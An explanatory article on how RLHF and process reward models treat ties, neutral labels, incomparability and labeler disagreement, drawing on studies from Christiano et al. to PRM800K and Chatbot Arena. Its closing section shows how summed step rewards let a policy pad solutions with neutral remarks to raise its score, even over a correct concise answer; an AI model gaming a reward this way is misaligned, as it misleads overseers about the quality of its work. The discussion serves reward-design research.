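# Neutral, tied and disputed labels in training AI systems on human feedback

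## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognize a good result but cannot easily write down a rule for one, such as answering everyday questions. A *labeler* judges the system's outputs. A *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number, learns from those judgments to score outputs that no labeler has seen. The *policy* is the system that the developers want to improve. The reward model scores the policy's outputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores.

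Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran this loop on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. Language model developers later adopted the same design, with written answers instead of clips. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a strong language model, rather than a person, now picks the winners in most of the popular datasets for one common family of training methods.

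Labelers commonly make two kinds of judgment. In a *comparison*, the labeler reads two answers to a prompt, such as "How do I get red wine out of a wool sweater?", and says which is better. In the other kind, the labeler judges a single item, giving an answer a thumbs up or down or a score from 1 to 5, or marking each of its steps. For the wine question, a labeler might mark "blot the stain with a dry cloth" as positive, "rub it hard with hot water" as negative, and "lay the sweater on a table" as neutral. A reward model that learns from such marks and scores each step is a *process reward model*, and Lambert writes that its labels are usually coded as 1, −1 and 0. For whole answers, developers mostly train on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores in some domains.

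### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A comparison yields a winner, while a reward model has to return a number for each answer. The standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the *reward gap* d, the score of A minus the score of B, into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Chess ratings work in much the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either answer is good, and it still produces a winner when both answers would ruin the sweater.

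Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for one comparison is −log σ(d) if the labeler picked A and −log σ(−d) if the labeler picked B. The last column of the table below gives the average of the two, which is the loss when A and B are each picked half the time.

| Reward gap d | P(A beats B) | Loss if A wins | Loss if B wins | Loss at half and half |
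|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.55 |

Suppose that A and B give the same advice in different words, and the labeler, who has to pick a winner, clicks A. The correct gap between their scores is 0, but the loss is 0.69 there, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. The pull toward a wider gap has strength 1 − σ(d), which is 0.50 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, so this arbitrary click pulls hardest at the start, when the scores are already correct.

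If many labelers compared the same pair, half of the meaningless clicks would go each way and they would cancel out, and the last column has its minimum at a gap of 0. But *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that real datasets typically hold only one comparison for any pair of answers. The clicks then have to cancel across similar pairs elsewhere in the data, which fails if labelers break ties by habit. A labeler who always clicks the longer of two equal answers teaches the reward model to score longer answers higher. Some evidence of the damage comes from work on training video generators. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the standard loss often puts sizeable gaps between the scores of tied clips, and it uses a variant that gives ties their own probability.

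A different remedy keeps the formula and changes the target. A *soft label* is a target t between 0 and 1 in place of a definite winner, and the loss becomes

−[t log σ(d) + (1 − t) log σ(−d)]

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = t. A target of 0.5 pulls the gap to 0, and a target of 0.6, which might represent three of five labelers choosing A, pulls it to about 0.41. Christiano and colleagues set the target to 0.5 when a contractor judged two clips equally good, and left the pair out of the training data when the contractor could not compare them. They also assumed that 10 percent of all answers were random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. This assumption limits how much a single surprising answer can add to the loss, but it applies equally to every comparison, so it does not single out the doubtful ones.

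The model also uses how often people choose an answer to measure how much better it is, an approach that *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* disputes. If 95 percent of labelers prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and 95 percent prefer laundry advice that does not shrink the sweater, the model gives both pairs a score gap of about 3.

### Training the policy without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that applies the same loss to the policy itself. In ordinary RLHF, the policy maximizes its expected score minus a penalty, of weight β, for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the policy's own starting point. The exact solution gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. DPO solves this equation for the score. An answer's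 implied score is β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts B's score from A's, and the difference serves as d in the Bradley-Terry loss. Each training step then raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, with weight σ(−d) when d is the winner's score minus the loser's. At the start, the policy and reference model coincide, so d is 0 and every pair gets the same weight of 0.5, whether the labeler found A far better or clicked at random. A bad label also affects the policy more directly. With β at 0.1, a d of 1 means that the odds of the policy producing A over B have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model.

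### What a middle answer can mean

If the labeler also has a middle button, a target of 0.5 is correct for the clicks that mean "equally good". In the sweater example, the two answers list the same steps, and the labeler has understood both and has nothing more to find out.

*Incomparability* looks similar to equality on the screen. For example, answer A offers a quick method that may leave a faint mark, and answer B offers a safe one that takes all afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) calls options incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other, and gives the example of choosing between studying law and studying philosophy. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) describes incomparability as a lack of information, so it constrains a ranking less than equality, which is a claim about the two options.

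Philosophers use the small improvement argument to distinguish equal answers from incomparable ones. If answers A and B were equal, correcting a spelling mistake in A would make it better than B. A labeler who was torn between speed and safety will still be torn after the correction, so the answers were not equal. No set of scores can reproduce this, because when the gap between two scores is 0, any gain for A makes A the favorite. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test does not prove incomparability in a strict sense, because "better than" may be vague in such cases. The objection changes little for a training set, because in either case a target of 0.5 records an equality that the labeler never asserted.

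Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, trace the difference between conflict and indifference to the several priorities that one person holds. People asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers have strong reasons on both sides, whereas they have hardly any reason to spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They prove that Bradley-Terry and related models fit only people for whom all the evidence reduces to one difference in scores, so that indecision is only noise between two decisive answers. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when a single button covered both conflict and indifference.

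A labeler may also be unable to choose out of *ignorance*. Suppose answer A recommends vinegar, answer B recommends hydrogen peroxide, and the labeler doesn't know what either does to wool. One answer may be much better, in which case a target of 0.5 trains the model toward a gap of 0 when the true gap is large. A labeler who knows textiles could settle the matter, but sometimes nobody could, because the right method depends on the sweater's dye and the prompt doesn't mention it. The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors covered both equality and ignorance. For a task with a swinging pendulum, they told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. But the "can't tell" button was also for clips that a contractor understood but found hard to evaluate.

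A single label for a whole answer can also hide the difference between a neutral answer and a mixed one. "Wool needs careful cleaning" is correct but useless. Another answer might correctly say to rinse a wool sweater in cold water, then recommend a hot tumble dryer, which will shrink it. Both answers might get 3 out of 5. Rating each step would separate them, because the harmless remark would be rated neutral and the dryer advice negative.

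Labeling instructions don't cover every case. For example, an answer may recommend a stain remover by brand name when the guidelines don't mention brands. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls this ambiguity and distinguishes it from impossibility, where the item lacks the necessary information, and from error, where the labeler has not followed the instructions. Ambiguity can be addressed with better instructions, but not by retraining the labelers, which helps only with error.

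In all these situations, the doubt lies in a single labeler's judgment, or in the item or instructions given to that labeler. *Disagreement* needs at least two people, and neither has to be in doubt. One labeler may be certain that the three-line answer about the sweater is better while another is just as certain about the full page, and a middle value appears only when somebody merges their votes. Some of this variation is random and some is systematic, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses that distinction to decide what a model could learn from it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices are not enough to identify the groups in a mixed population of labelers, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. For example, if 60 percent of labelers firmly want the short answer and 40 percent firmly want the long one, the pooled data look just like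 those from a uniform population that slightly prefers the short answer.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, measured what happens when a designer ignores these distinctions. They posed 15 hypothetical choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Sixty participants had to pick a patient, and 62 others could also choose to flip a coin, which they did in 275 of 930 answers. The group without a coin gave 83 percent of its votes to the more popular patients. In the other group, that share is 89 percent if the coin flips are discarded and 77 percent if each flip counts as half a vote for either patient. McElfresh and colleagues rejected the idea that either treatment is equivalent to a forced choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that about 71 percent of the would-be coin flips go to the more popular patient once people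 have to choose, so many undecided participants had a preference. The exact percentages probably do not carry over to chat answers, because people may flip a coin over a kidney to avoid responsibility for a life. The experiment does show that an undecided answer need not mean a person would pick either option with equal probability, and that discarding such answers can also distort the result.

### Where the designer has to choose

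How an unclear judgment is treated depends on decisions at four points, the first of which is the choice of answer options. If labelers can choose only A or B, every situation described above is recorded as a preference for one of them, and no later step can recover the original judgment. Labelers may not use an option for unclear cases even when they have one, especially if the labeler is a language model. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked two models about preferences that could not be determined from the given information. When comparing bundles of items, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite solution. Human labelers also vary widely in how often they use such an option. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou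 and Diegoli, 2026) examined a large collection of emotion labels in which some people never marked a text as "very unclear" and one did so about 12.6 percent of the time.

The designer next decides what training target, if any, to give a middle answer. They can discard the answer, set its target to 0.5, give it its own class or pick a winner at random, and each choice reflects an assumption about what the labeler meant.

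When several people judge the same item, *aggregation* merges their answers into one target. Majority voting keeps only the most common answer, while a soft label records the share of labelers behind each answer. Three of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were ambiguous but needed a single label for each. Soft labels preserve more information, though Öhman and colleagues stress that they do not record what produced the shares. A target of 0.5 may come from one labeler who marked a tie, two who confidently disagreed, or two who guessed.

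The last decision is how much reward to give the policy for saying that it does not know what peroxide does to wool, relative to a right answer and a wrong one. The designer also has to decide how to handle uncertainty in the reward model itself. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and used the spread of their predictions to select the next clips for the contractors, but the policy received only the average. With two models, for example, the policy would get the same reward if both predicted 2 as it would if one predicted 0 and the other 4.

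## Which answers the labeler is allowed to give

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors four keys. The left and right arrows picked a clip, the up arrow recorded a tie and the down arrow recorded "can't tell". Only the "can't tell" comparisons were left out of the training data. The instructions influenced which key contractors pressed. For several of the simulated robots, they included a tiebreaker. If two hopping robots had done about equally well at moving to the right, for example, the one whose center was higher won. In the Atari games, contractors had to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. They could treat a clip that began after the player had died as "purely average play", which ranked an uninformative clip between good and bad play.

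In some experiments, a program replaced the contractors and chose whichever clip earned more points. In games where points are rare, both clips often earned nothing, and the program recorded a tie. Christiano and colleagues found these ties informative as long as they were not too common. For example, a tie between a player standing still and a player firing at nothing trains the reward model to give firing no value in itself.

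Their allowance for 10 percent random answers also changes how ties work. The predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. A tie then adds at most about 1.5 to the loss, however far apart the two scores are. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the loss from a tie keeps growing, by about 0.5 for each extra point of gap. With the allowance, a tie still pulls together scores that are fairly close, but it has almost no effect on scores that are far apart.

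### Four schemes for language models

Developers of language models still asked labelers to compare responses, but changed the answers they could choose from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early assistant from Anthropic. Meta documented its labeling schemes in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

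| Project | What the labeler could answer | What the developer did with unclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Left, right, tie, can't tell | Set ties to 0.5, dropped "can't tell" |
| InstructGPT | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers with ties, a rating of each from 1 to 7, or a skip | Dropped ties |
| Anthropic's assistant | A or B, in several strengths | Dropped the weakest strength, gave the rest equal weight |
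| *Llama 2* | A or B, then "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" | Asked for a smaller score gap where the preference was weaker |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | A or B, then "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" | Dropped the two weaker levels |

OpenAI encouraged its labelers to tie outputs of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. Ranking many answers at once reduces the information lost. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and if a labeler sorts the nine into three groups of three, 9 pairs are ties and 27 remain. Two answers in the same group have the same results against the six answers outside it, so the reward model still gets indirect evidence that they are about equally good. When a labeler sees only two answers and ties them, dropping the tie discards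 all the evidence from that comparison.

The skip was for prompts whose task was very unclear. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations also called for a tie when two similarly helpful outputs were false or harmful in different ways and the labeler could not tell which was more likely to hurt someone.

Anthropic's interface had no tie button. When two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, and especially when both had serious problems, crowdworkers had to choose one of the small buttons toward the middle. Anthropic then excluded every comparison that used the weakest strength. The weakest buttons therefore served as both a tie and a skip, but they also recorded slight but real preferences, which were excluded too. A labeler who pressed one step further from the middle would have put an equal pair into the training data as a full win.

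The weakest preference rating Meta offered labelers for Llama 2 combined "negligibly better" with "unsure", although a labeler can be unsure about a pair in which one answer is far better. Meta tested its helpfulness reward model on new comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. The model picked the labeler's choice in 80.7 percent of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 percent of the "better" pairs, 60.9 percent of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7 percent of the pairs with the weakest rating. *Llama 2* attributes the decline to labelers' subjectivity and their reliance on fine details, and notes that people also agree with each other less on similar pairs. A figure near 50 percent could mean that labelers saw no difference, or that they saw one the reward model failed to detect.

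For Llama 3, Meta renamed the weakest level "marginally better", which left labelers no way to say they were unsure. It also began discarding comparisons rated "marginally better" or "slightly better", even when the labeler was certain of the small difference.

Editing an answer takes more work than pressing a button, but it can save some pairs that a developer would otherwise discard. Llama 3's labelers could improve the answer they had chosen, which produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. When they judged the model's use of tools such as a search engine and found major problems in both messages, they edited one instead of choosing. Anthropic offered some of its workers a similar feature and stored the edit as the winner over the original. If both sweater answers recommend a hot dryer, a labeler who deletes that line from one creates a pair with a clear winner.

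### Separating ties from skips

A tie between two excellent answers and a tie between two terrible ones have the same effect on the Bradley-Terry loss. Some recent projects let labelers mark the second kind separately. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which labelers chose between A, B, "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option combines two different situations, since a labeler can be sure that both answers are wrong. In the audit, length, fluency and formatting counted only when the answers were otherwise tied, which turns some ties into narrow wins based on style.

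*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of comparisons, has a stricter rule. Labelers may choose "Neither response is valid" only when both responses are so bad that there is no point in naming a winner and both score 1 or 2 for helpfulness. If both could be better but follow the prompt without a critical error, the labeler must state a preference. Labelers also write a short justification, even when they reject both responses, so the option saves them little work.

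*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) gave the people who judged its image pairs a single "tie/no clear preference" button, which covered images that matched the description equally well and images that matched it equally badly. This was enough for the study, which only needed to confirm that most people preferred the correct image. The button would be a poor source of training targets, because it doesn't distinguish labelers who judged the images equal from labelers who couldn't decide.

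A conflict between two qualities calls for a different change, which is to let labelers judge each quality separately. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), labelers write their own criteria and say for each one whether A is better, B is better or both are equivalent. They can then mark the quick method for the sweater as better on speed and the safe method as better on safety, without having to record the pair as a tie. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts before the reward model can return a single score.

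Other designs discourage labelers from answering "equal." *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study in which five volunteers compared clips of animated robots and could press the space bar for "equal," but were supposed to avoid it. For doubtful pairs, the screen showed each clip's total score under the task's built-in reward. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy. But when a volunteer used the score to break a tie, the label came from the built-in reward, even though it was treated as a human preference.

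### Graded preferences and single ratings

A Likert scale, a row of graded options, lets the labeler say how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert calls it the most common way to collect preferences and notes that the number of options matters. A five-point scale has a middle option, but the eight-point scale in some early work doesn't, so labelers can't choose a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes finer methods, such as a slider from −1 to 1 on which the distance from the center is proportional to the difference in reward. A labeler who knows that the answers are equal and one who knows nothing about the subject may both leave the slider at 0.

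The size of a preference is also easy to confuse with the labeler's confidence in it. A labeler may be certain that answer A is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) asked labelers for their confidence on a nine-point scale. Because people use such scales differently, the project calculated a separate threshold for each labeler, above which it expected that person to agree with the researchers 80 percent of the time. It used only comparisons above the threshold when deciding which reward model was best.

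*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) checked whether people's graded answers stay the same over time. Participants used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons, a small sample that leaves the figure uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. The measure is also somewhat strict, because it counts a small change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure. The "slightly better" answers were inconsistent enough that the project tested its models only on the "much better" ones.

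Rating each answer separately can show that both are good or both are bad, which a comparison cannot. Two answers rated 5 out of 7 are tied, so the labeler doesn't need a tie button. However, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that absolute scores tended to drift during training because labelers adjusted to the policy's changing outputs. A 5 given in the last week may therefore describe a better answer than a 5 given in the first. Comparing answers from the same week avoids this problem. Lambert writes that developers commonly train on rankings and keep the ratings as extra information.

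The length of the scale also affects how often ties occur. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected ratings from 1 to 100 for written or spoken responses, then separately asked for a preference, with the option to tie. On such a long scale, a person who finds two answers equal may still rate them 71 and 73, and only the second question shows whether that difference reflects a preference. By contrast, PRM800K, a dataset about the steps of mathematical solutions, has only positive, negative and neutral labels.

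### What people do with a middle option

Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering a "no opinion" answer. One view is that it removes guesses by people who have no opinion. The other is that it invites people to *satisfice*, or settle for an easy answer instead of working out what they think. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, compared the two views in nine experiments within three household surveys. If the option mainly removed guesses, the remaining answers should have been more consistent over time than answers to questions without it, but the researchers found no such benefit. The option was most popular with less educated people, with people who put little effort into answering, and on questions late in the survey.

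People may choose the middle option on a scale to avoid admitting that they have no opinion. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked survey respondents who had chosen the midpoint what they meant by it, and found that this was true of the great majority.

These results make it hard to design a good labeling screen. If there is a tie button but no skip button, labelers who don't know which answer is better will probably choose the tie, and a target of 0.5 then treats the two answers as equally good. But if there is a skip button, some labelers who could have given a useful answer will press it. The kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues supports this, because many of the people who would have flipped a coin seem to have had a preference. Paid labelers may have more reason than survey respondents to save effort. Anthropic paid many of its crowdworkers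 by the task, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this rewarded quicker conversations.

The comparison with surveys is limited because survey respondents report their own attitudes, which they may be able to work out if they try. A labeler who has never heard of peroxide damaging wool can't find the answer by thinking harder, so a forced choice produces a guess. The case against a skip button is therefore stronger for questions of taste, such as whether an answer should be shorter, than for questions of fact that the labeler can't check.

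*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) borrows the idea of a *non-attitude* from survey research, meaning an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it. The paper recommends excluding such answers or giving them less weight, and names low consistency on a repeated question as a sign of them. It treats preferences that people construct on the spot, from whatever features stand out, as a weak signal that calls for better questions. To tell either of these from a settled opinion, a developer has to pay labelers to answer some questions twice.

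### Draws in public arenas

Unpaid users of public arenas often choose a draw. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and then pick a winner or declare a draw. The results determine each model's rating. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 160,000 of these comparisons in three datasets and found that roughly 30 to 40 percent in each dataset were draws.

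Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that the players are equally strong. In the Elo system, the expected result for model A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. After the battle, A's rating changes by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the update. Suppose A is 200 points ahead, so that E is 0.76. With K at 32, a draw costs A about 8 points and gives them to B. If the question was "What is the capital of France?" and both models answered "Paris", the stronger model loses points for a correct answer that almost any model would have given.

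Tang and colleagues tested whether updating ratings after draws helps. They went through the battles in order and predicted each result, including draws, from the ratings at that moment. When they skipped the updates after draws, accuracy rose by a relative average of 3.0 percent for Elo, 1.1 percent for a Bradley-Terry system, and 0.7 and 0.5 percent for two others. For Elo on battles between search systems, for example, accuracy went from 43.9 to 45.0 percent. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data. Ignoring draws even improved the prediction of draws.

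To find out what draws reflect, Tang and colleagues had a language model rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were more likely on the easiest questions (risk ratio 1.37) and the most objective ones (1.35). It hardly mattered how close the two competing models' ratings were. Draws were slightly less likely only in the tenth of battles with the widest rating differences (risk ratios 0.89 to 0.96).

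A draw can thus be an accurate judgment of two answers and still be weak evidence about the models that wrote them. A reward model scores answers to a particular prompt, and two correct answers about the capital of France should get the same score, so these results don't count against a target of 0.5 for that pair. They do matter when a developer compares two versions of a policy, because many draws may only mean that the test questions were too easy to reveal a difference. If labelers have only a single draw button, the developer also can't tell whether both answers were good, both were bad or the user could not decide.

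### Reading labels into users' replies

Most people who use a chatbot never press a rating button, but their next message sometimes shows what they thought of the answer. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. A language model labeled the messages, and the users never saw the label options. In a first sample of 10,000 messages, about 82 percent were neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. Peng and colleagues inspected 200 messages by hand and found that about 86 percent of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. If a user asks about a wine stain and then about pasta, the second question doesn't show whether the stain advice worked.

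For the full dataset, the classifier had five options: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues describe a cautious rule that counts a message as neutral unless there is strong evidence for another option. They later removed the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 examples with scores from 1 to 4 and no middle category.

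The classifier's prompt contains a fallback that weakens this rule. If a message is unclear, the classifier may rate the chatbot's answer instead, marking a good answer as positive engagement, a poor one as explicit rejection and an average one as neutral. This conflicts with another part of the prompt, which reserves positive engagement for messages with clear positive emotion. Only the highest category always requires explicit satisfaction from the user. Labels from the fallback reflect the classifier's rating of the answer, but the dataset presents them as the user's reaction. The experiments do not measure the effect of these labels separately.

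Peng and colleagues tested a second way of recovering neutral messages. They relabeled a message as positive if it closely resembled one with positive feedback no more than two turns away. They assumed that a satisfied user had probably liked the answers in between, and 18 of the 20 examples checked supported this. The step added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29 percent. Without it, the smaller of their two reward models chose the better answer less often, with accuracy falling from 79.3 to 77.3 percent on chat and from 75.6 to 73.6 percent on mathematics.

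Messages with an obvious meaning caused a larger problem. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, and the classifier counted these complaints as evidence of a bad answer. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3 percent of the final dataset. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which the reward model preferred a justified refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. But on harmless requests, they lowered the share of cases in which it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

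## Neutral labels on the steps of a solution

Many steps in a solution to a mathematics problem are neither mistakes nor progress, such as restating the question, stating a plan or copying out an earlier equation. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built the best-known collection of labels for such steps, PRM800K, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, one step per line, and labelers marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

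The neutral option let Lightman and colleagues put off deciding how to handle ambiguous steps until they used the reward model, when they could count neutral as either positive or negative.

### Two definitions of neutral

The main text of *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The labeling instructions instead define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, but does not move toward the solution. A step that meets the same four criteria and also moves toward the solution is positive, and every other step is negative.

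Suppose the problem is to solve 2x + 6 = 10 for x. The step "The equation has one unknown" is correct but makes no progress, so it fits the instructions' definition of neutral. The step "We could try values of x one at a time" is a poor but valid suggestion, so it fits the main text's definition. A developer might want to ignore the first step and discourage the second, but both get the same label. Labelers worked from the instructions, so most neutral labels in PRM800K probably mean "correct, but no progress", which is a definite judgment, unlike a skip. Labelers had a separate flag for steps they didn't know how to label, and they rarely used it.

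In the first phase of the project, solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made hardly any progress. Labelers rated several alternatives for each next step, and the solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. When every alternative was negative, labelers could write their own step. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5 percent of the dataset.

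For the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues mostly selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest reward model, because such a solution must contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. They did this for ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds. Only 13 percent of the solutions reached the correct answer, although 74 percent of the labeled steps were correct.

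Before the second phase, labelers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 screening questions. Each round included another 10 to 20 test problems, and Lightman and colleagues removed labelers whose quality dropped too far. For these checks, the researchers marked the steps that a labeler could reasonably call incorrect and tested whether labelers consistently did so. A labeler could therefore pass even if they distinguished neutral from positive steps in an unusual way.

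Some later projects may not offer a neutral label. In the labeling tool Potato, the neutral button is off by default, according to the tool's documentation, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*. It is also unavailable when labelers only have to find the first error.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probability that a step was positive, neutral or negative. They tested it with *best-of-N selection*, in which a fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one.

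To compare solutions, the reward model must give each one a single score. If neutral counts as positive, a step's score is the probability of positive plus the probability of neutral. If neutral counts as negative, the score is the probability of positive alone. The solution's score is either the product of its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is acceptable, or the lowest step score. Lightman and colleagues tried all four combinations on 500 test problems, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The table gives the share of problems for which the chosen solution had the correct final answer.

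| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

Counting neutral as positive solved four more problems out of 500 with the product and one fewer with the minimum. Even the difference of four could easily be chance. If the two rules led to different results on only four problems, counting neutral as positive solved all four, but four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight. If the rules differed on more problems and some of the differences canceled out, the evidence is weaker.

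In these results, the decision had little effect on how often this reward model found a correct answer among solutions from this generator. Having step labels at all mattered more. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model found the correct answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

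The test did not measure whether the chosen solutions were clear or full of useless remarks, because the program checked only the final answer. The test also used a single reward model, trained on all three labels, and varied only how that model's predictions were converted into scores. Merging neutral labels with positive ones before training might have had a different effect. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train a policy, so the generator could not adapt to how neutral steps were scored.

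A small average difference can hide large differences between individual solutions. In the invented example below, the reward model rates the second step of solution X as probably neutral, and each step of solution Y as probably positive but with a 15 percent chance of being wrong.

| | Solution X | Solution Y |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: positive, neutral, negative | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 |
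| Step 2: positive, neutral, negative | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 |
| Step 3: positive, neutral, negative | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 |
| Product, neutral as positive | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.90 | 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61 |
| Product, neutral as negative | 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.16 | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.51 |

X scores much higher than Y if neutral counts as positive and much lower if it counts as negative. Using the minimum gives the same reversal, with X ahead by 0.95 to 0.85 in the first case and behind by 0.20 to 0.80 in the second. If "neutral" means correct but useless, X is the better choice for someone who wants a correct answer, since it probably contains no mistake, but the case for X is weaker if "neutral" means subtly misleading. A developer could also give neutral steps partial credit, and in this example X overtakes Y on the product once a neutral step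 is worth about 0.59 of a positive one.

### What neutral steps earn in reinforcement learning

Best-of-N selection does not reward useless steps. Every step score is at most 1, so an extra step cannot raise the product or the minimum unless it changes the scores of later steps. The product has a slight bias against long solutions, as Lightman and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning algorithms, however, usually add rewards, so a policy can learn to write more of whatever is rewarded.

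Suppose that a positive step earns 1, a negative step earns −1 and a neutral step earns v. The total for a solution is then

total = (number of positive steps) − (number of negative steps) + v × (number of neutral steps)

The table compares this sum with the minimum for four solutions.

| Steps in the solution | Sum, v = 1 | Sum, v = 0 | Sum, v = −1 | Minimum, v = 1 | Minimum, v = 0 | Minimum, v = −1 |
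|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 positive | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 positive, 10 neutral | 15 | 5 | −5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 positive, 1 negative, 10 neutral | 13 | 3 | −7 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 neutral | 10 | 0 | −10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If neutral steps score 1, padding raises the total as much as progress does, and a padded solution with a mistake (13) beats a concise correct one (5). If they score 0, padding doesn't change the total. If they score −1, every harmless remark lowers the total as much as a mistake does, so the policy scores higher if it drops explanations or merges them into other steps. Averaging the scores instead of summing them doesn't solve the problem. With v at 1, ten neutral remarks dilute the mistake and raise the flawed solution's average from 0.6 to 0.87.

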